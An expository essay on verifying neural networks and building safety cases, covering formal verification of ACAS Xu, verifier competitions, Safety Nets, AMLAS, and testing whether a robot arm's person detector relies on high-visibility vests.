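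The failed proof revealed that mistake. If the specification contains the same error as the network, the solver finds no counterexample. Suppose the engineers who build the table and the person who writes the properties both take a positive angle to mean "from the right", when in the sensor's output it means "from the left". The network learns to turn towards the intruder, and the solver proves that it always does so, as specified.

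### What current verifiers attempt

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, by translating a standard problem in logic, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron is enough to test a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

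y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause's y value is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is, so the y values of n clauses can add up to n only if some choice satisfies all of them. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and no known method solves all of those in polynomial time.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and sets no limit on the size of network that can be verified. Levy and Perl infer from it that verification is infeasible beyond a few thousand neurons, but researchers now attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 553 networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition, a VGG-16 that classifies photographs, has 138 million.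 The 18 test problems for VGG-16 range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values slightly. The researchers who proposed the test problems chose these sizes, and a verifier may still run out of time. Another set of problems uses two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, which correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary test images.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other, the property holds. If not, the tool splits the problem into parts and tightens the bounds on each. Two researchers created the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

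A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is a known source of errors, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers round them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result.

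For image classifiers, the property tested or proved is usually that small changes to an image leave the predicted class unchanged. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) call this label preservation in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* A network that gives the same wrong class to a stop sign and all its slightly altered versions satisfies this property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang avoid this problem by requiring the true class for the original image and every altered version.

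Neither version would expose the ruler classifier. A proof might cover every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most 1/255 of its range. None of this enormous number of images has a ruler pasted in, because a ruler changes its pixels by far more. A developer could choose a more useful region by blending a photograph with a copy that contains a ruler, in any proportion from 0 to 100%. Only the blending proportion varies in this region, and a proof would cover every strength of the ruler. It would still apply only to one photograph and one ruler in one position.

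### Storing every error

A developer who has a complete table of correct answers can avoid the solver. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. One system advises turns, and the other advises climbs and descents.

They trained networks on the whole table, then compared the networks' advice with every entry and listed each error with the table's answer. In use, the system first checks this list for the current situation and returns the stored answer if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer. Memorising the training data, normally a fault in a classifier, is the aim here because the table contains every case the networks will be given.

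| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks reproduce, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored errors | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, so the limit EASA wants on performance lost in operation is zero for situations on the grid. A worse network would need a longer list of errors, but the combined system's advice would be just as correct.

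An aircraft is rarely exactly at a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. In the turning system, 40,000 and 48,000 feet are neighbouring distances on the grid, and the angles are 9° apart. An intruder at 43,000 feet gets the advice for 40,000, and the comparison with the table doesn't show whether that advice is right. An earlier Safety Net from another group used verifiers to check 304,000 continuous boxes instead of separate points. This covers the positions between grid points, but the group did it only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

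The memory savings are less convincing than the correctness. The table of at least 4 GiB that Christensen and colleagues use for comparison comes from the much more detailed ACAS X. Storing the advice for every entry of their own reduced tables, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the Safety Nets themselves. However, they present the work as a demonstration on a reduced system, and a full grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries, where each grid here has 53,792.

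The table is also only as good as the flight model it is based on. If a turn recommended in the table is bad, the Safety Net will reproduce it exactly.

### A specification for pedestrians

A classifier that detects pedestrians has no such table. Even a small colour photograph, with 150,528 pixel values, has more possible versions than anyone could list. But the number of inputs is not the main obstacle to proof. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies 15 networks whose weights a language model wrote from a description of the task. It proves 12 of them exactly right on every input in a stated domain, with rounding taken into account. The proof for a network that checks completed Sudokus covers all 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid, or about 2 × 10⁷⁷.

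The proof is possible because the rules of Sudoku fit in a few lines. The same method exposes mistakes when there is a rule to check the network against. The network that calculates the day of the week was off by one day for every date because the language model had misremembered a constant. Correcting the constant made the network exact for the years 1600 to 2399. Outside that range it still outputs a weekday, with no sign that the proof no longer applies.

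Nobody can write a comparable rule for pedestrians. In terms of pixel values, it would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and a person in a wheelchair, but exclude a life-size poster. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe traffic signs as complex to specify too. They mention cars that misread a sign after someone had altered the digit 3 on it, and no formula determines how much alteration a classifier should tolerate. All 45 traffic-sign problems in the 2026 competition concern whether the class stays the same under small pixel changes to a few chosen images, without defining what counts as a stop sign.

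A second network can serve as the missing definition, as Cheng and colleagues' bend detector did, but its errors then become errors in the specification. Developers more often use images that people have labelled. Each label gives the right answer for one image but not for similar images, so the developer must again rely on sampling and the rule of three. To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 independent examples without a miss, drawn from the conditions of use. If the people who labelled them made one mistake in a thousand, a perfect detector would appear to fail about 300 times, and someone would have to decide in each case whether the detector or the label was wrong.

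## Where property checks fit in a safety argument

No single test or proof can show that a person detector is safe, so its developer has to combine several kinds of evidence and explain why they are enough. Safety engineers set this out in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some standards for nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control require one.

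### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the robot arm in this hall stops before it can hit anyone". The argument splits this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test result or inspection record to support it. The case also states its context, in this example the arm, the cameras and the hall, because the argument may not hold anywhere else. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which covers automated vehicles, notes that safety on the road means the absence of unreasonable risk. The argument therefore has to describe the risk that remains and justify accepting it.

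A *defeater* is a doubt that would break the argument if justified. Some defeaters concern the evidence, such as wrong labels in the test set. Others concern the step from evidence to claim, and these are easier to miss. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tested classifiers of brain signals together with a mathematical certificate that limits how far a network's outputs can move when its input changes slightly. The certificate stayed valid for all nine people tested, but one network's accuracy fell by 25.7% under deliberate small changes to the input. The limit was loose enough for the predicted class to change within it. A safety case that cited this certificate as evidence of accuracy would have reached a false conclusion even though the certificate was valid. *E-LENS* (2025) classes both such fallacies and gaps in the evidence as "assurance weakeners".

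The best-known method for building safety arguments for learned models is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, which the developer fills in with evidence from the project.

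Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the method with a car that must obey stop signs. They start from the hazard of driving through a junction without stopping and derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. They then translate this and two other requirements into a score the developer can measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The developer has to justify each translation, because a detector could reach that score and still fail the 95% requirement.

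AMLAS expects requirements for at least the model's performance and its robustness to changing conditions. Its templates have no separate claim about which properties the model relies on, but a developer can add one by treating a property as another condition to vary. The stop-sign example varies six conditions, such as rain and glare, at three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. If a person detector had the same number of combinations, adding three kinds of clothing would raise the total to 5,184.

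### A machine that stops for people

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that shares a hall with workers and driverless vehicles. A network processes images from three ceiling cameras. The arm must stop for a person but may keep working when a vehicle passes. The table breaks the top-level claim for such a machine into six smaller claims.

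| Claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain: the stated conditions match the hall | site survey, limits on light and walking speed | some workers wear fire-protection suits that nobody listed |
| Data: the images cover those conditions | counts for each condition, checks on labels | nearly all the images of people were taken in daylight |
| Error rate: the detector misses people rarely enough | tests on independent entries in normal operation | more misses than the limit allows |
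| Reliance: the detector responds to people's bodies | property checks | detection drops when people take off their vests |
| Monitoring: the arm stops when the detector can't be trusted | fault tests on cameras and software | the arm keeps moving with a dirty lens |
| Change control: the evidence belongs to the installed version | records that link each test to a version | an update goes live without new tests |

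The claims in a safety argument depend on one another. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that nobody walks faster than 1.6 metres a second. If the detector needs nine frames at 30 frames a second to reach a decision, a person can cover almost half a metre before it does, so the arm must start stopping while the person is that much farther away. If someone runs, the assumption about the domain is false and the calculated stopping distance is no longer valid.

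The error rate is a bigger problem. On the researchers' test images, the network missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. Their limit was one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculated that combining nine consecutive frames would meet this limit, because the probability of missing a person in all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million.

As they point out, this works only if the misses are independent, and the failures they found suggest that they aren't. The network had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with one whose body was mostly hidden by a box. Both people look much the same a thirtieth of a second later. If the network misses the same quarter of people in every frame, combining nine frames doesn't reduce the miss rate.

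The calculation also compares the probability of missing a person in all nine frames with a limit per hour. Suppose ten people an hour enter the arm's path and the network has nine frames to detect each one. Even if misses were independent from frame to frame, the network would miss about four people in 100,000 hours, while the limit allows one.

The 25% is not an estimate for normal operation either, because the test set deliberately included difficult scenes. AMLAS also recommends difficult verification data, which are good for finding faults. But the rule of three needs cases drawn from normal use, so the developer has to collect a second set to support the claim about the error rate.

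Kurzidem and colleagues reject mean average precision, the score in the AMLAS example, as a safety measure. The score combines misses, false alarms and errors of position, so a detector that misses more people can make up for it by raising fewer false alarms or locating people more accurately. Their objection seems right for an arm that could injure someone.

### Testing reliance on a high-visibility vest

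Workers in such a hall usually wear high-visibility vests, so "bright yellow" predicts "person" very well in the training images. A network could learn to detect the vest and make little use of the body.

The site's vest rule does not make this acceptable, because when someone breaks the rule, the detector may fail too, and then neither protects them. Suppose one entry in 200 is by somebody without a vest, such as a visitor, and the detector misses all of these people. With ten entries an hour, it would miss someone every 20 hours on average.

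The most direct check is to test the detector on the same person, in the same place and pose, with and without a vest. Say it finds the person in 398 of 400 trials with the vest and 340 of 400 without it. That result would defeat the claim that the detector doesn't rely on the vest. An ordinary test would hardly show the problem if 98% of the people in it wore vests, because the detector would still find 99.2% of all the people.

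A second check is to hang the vest on a barrel. If the arm stops, the vest alone is enough to trigger the detector. Stopping for a barrel is less dangerous than missing a person, but it shows the network has learned the wrong property. Testers could also cover a different part of the body each time, or remove the person and leave their toolbox and shadow.

The vest can also make detection worse. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests cars, suggests that such clothing can hide pedestrians from automatic braking systems. The tests used three 2023 car models, and according to Automotive Dive, reflective strips hindered some of them. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes night tests by the motoring organisation AAA in which the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance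 to a complete loss of detection. These systems differ from a factory camera, but the developer should count a change in either direction as a failure and repeat the trials in poor light.

Passing all these checks supports only the claim that the tested vests made little difference to the detection of the tested people under the tested conditions. The detector might still rely on helmets, or on the painted walkway where people usually stand. It might also detect standing people without vests and crouching people with vests, but miss crouching people without vests.

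It therefore helps to split the reliance claim in two. The first part is that the detector does not depend on any spurious property on a written list, and paired trials can support this well. The second is that the list contains every spurious property that matters. Heatmaps and searches for labelled neurons support this only weakly unless tests have shown that they can detect planted shortcuts. The safety case should record the second part as an open doubt and explain what protects people if the list is missing a property that matters.

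In Kurzidem and colleagues' system, that protection is a conventional program that detects movement. It doesn't need to recognise a person, so clothing should affect it less. Hawkins and colleagues allow a developer to set weaker requirements for a learned component when a separate, conventional one can cover its failures. But the two must not fail together, and here both could miss a worker who crouches without moving.

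### Monitoring and change control

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the system while it runs and switches to a safe mode when something is wrong. For the robot arm, a dark or frozen camera image should trigger a stop. This adds little support to the reliance claim, because a detector that misses a person without a vest may show no sign of uncertainty. It would also help to record every time the movement program detects something and the network detects nobody. Engineers could review these recordings for missed people, including people in kinds of clothing that nobody had tested.

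Offline monitoring checks for changes that undermine the requirements themselves. If the factory switches from yellow to red vests, the old trials no longer cover what people wear. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. The team then had to revisit the first stage of the safety case.

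Any change to the model can also invalidate some of the earlier evidence. Even moving a trained network to a small computer beside the machine can alter the network, because the software may store the weights less precisely. Under AMLAS, the developer therefore repeats verification on the installed hardware. This should include the vest trials, since a small overall loss of accuracy could mostly affect people without vests.

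In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes tying each test result to a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a result from an older version can't be used as evidence for the new one without detection. Zhao's prototype can then block a release that lacks the required results.

Rules for calculating new evidence from old are riskier. Zhao suggests 0.6 as a cautious score for a pair of models that vote together and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose 0.8 and 0.6 are the shares of people that two detectors find. If the arm stops when either detector finds someone, the pair finds at least 80% of people. If it stops only when both do, the pair could find as few as 40%, because the detectors may miss different people. A developer should therefore test the combination directly.

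### Evidence in existing schemes

The German testing body DGUV Test already uses checks very similar to the vest trials. Its *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) apply to cameras that warn the drivers of machines such as excavators. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, both with and without a vest and helmet, and the system must detect the person every time. Testers also put a cylinder about the size of a barrel in at least 10 positions, both plain and covered in high-visibility colour, and the system must never report it as a person. In further trials, an obstacle hides about a third of the person's body.

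None of this requires looking inside the network. The manufacturer knows in advance from the rules which property matters and what counts as a failure. EASA's request for evidence of no unintended behaviour is less specific.

However, the rules require as few as 43 trials in which the person is in plain view without the vest and helmet, and a system that succeeds in all 43 could still have a miss rate of about 7%. The rules also exclude fog and heavy rain and require at least 50 lux of light, roughly that of a dim living room, so a system that fails to detect people in reflective clothing on a dark site could pass. Because the rules cover warnings, a pass would not be enough for a camera that has to stop a machine by itself.

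Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces certification of an AI camera that stops machinery when a person enters a critical zone. The certificate is for SIL 1, the lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a broader catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, for developers and auditors of many kinds of AI system. For each area of risk, the developer sets criteria, documents the measures taken and judges whether they are enough. Unlike EASA's guidance, the catalogue also requires a documented sanity check of the explanation method itself. A randomisation test could serve as this check, but passing it would not show that the method can reveal reliance on a vest.

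At least one proposed safety argument uses evidence about a network's internal concepts. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (Schwalbe, 2022) develops a template for such an argument for car cameras, which aims to rule out poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic. To check the internal logic, Schwalbe trained small detectors on a network's activations and tested whether it represents relevant concepts, such as eyes, and whether those representations stay the same when an irrelevant property, such as body size, changes. A developer could use similar detectors to check whether the robot arm's network represents arms and legs similarly with and without a vest. This would not show whether the decision to stop depends on those representations.

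Published safety cases that rely on such evidence are hard to find. The 2025 stop-sign example and Kurzidem and colleagues' work on the robot arm include none, and their arguments rest mainly on requirements, data and measured performance.

### Whether approval should depend on an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether developers should have to explain a model before people trust it with something important. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models people can understand directly. She reasons that an explanation added afterwards is only an approximation, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original. She also disputes the common belief that understandable models must be less accurate.

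By contrast, the philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an account of its reasoning. He gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They consider current explanation methods too unreliable to justify individual decisions, recommend thorough validation instead, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

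Under Rudin's argument, the first question is whether the robot arm's job needs a neural network. A light barrier stops the arm whenever anything crosses a line, and an engineer can understand it completely. The factory wants a network because a barrier would also stop the arm for every passing vehicle. The safety case should state openly what the factory accepts in return for this gain in productivity.

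*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which a network uses 3D measurements to estimate how much of the space around a robot is occupied. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied and slows to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone is. The network doesn't have to tell a person from a vehicle, so learning to recognize vests would help it less. Its developers tested it in a factory but describe it as a research prototype without safety certification.

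If the arm must distinguish people from vehicles, a developer could follow Rudin by building a detector that first recognises body parts such as heads, arms and legs. Engineers could then see which parts it had found. But the score for "torso" might still respond to the vest, just as concept scores leak other information, so the developer would have to run the vest trials anyway.

London's argument also requires the detector to be validated on people without vests. As with the ruler classifier, a detector that recognised only vests could pass any number of tests in which everyone wore one. A trial of aspirin that leaves out some kinds of patient has a similar limit, but a detector can depend on details as incidental as the colour of a factory's workwear. If people without vests are rare, the developer has to arrange for some to be included in the tests.

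The vest trial measures performance and needs no explanation of the network, so London, and Ghassemi and her colleagues, could accept it. It also answers part of Rudin's concern, because it shows whether the detector depends on something it shouldn't. I would therefore require such trials before approving the arm, but I wouldn't require an explanation of each decision, because nobody has time to read one before the arm reaches them. Explanations are more useful to engineers choosing the next trial, or to an investigator finding out why the arm failed to stop.
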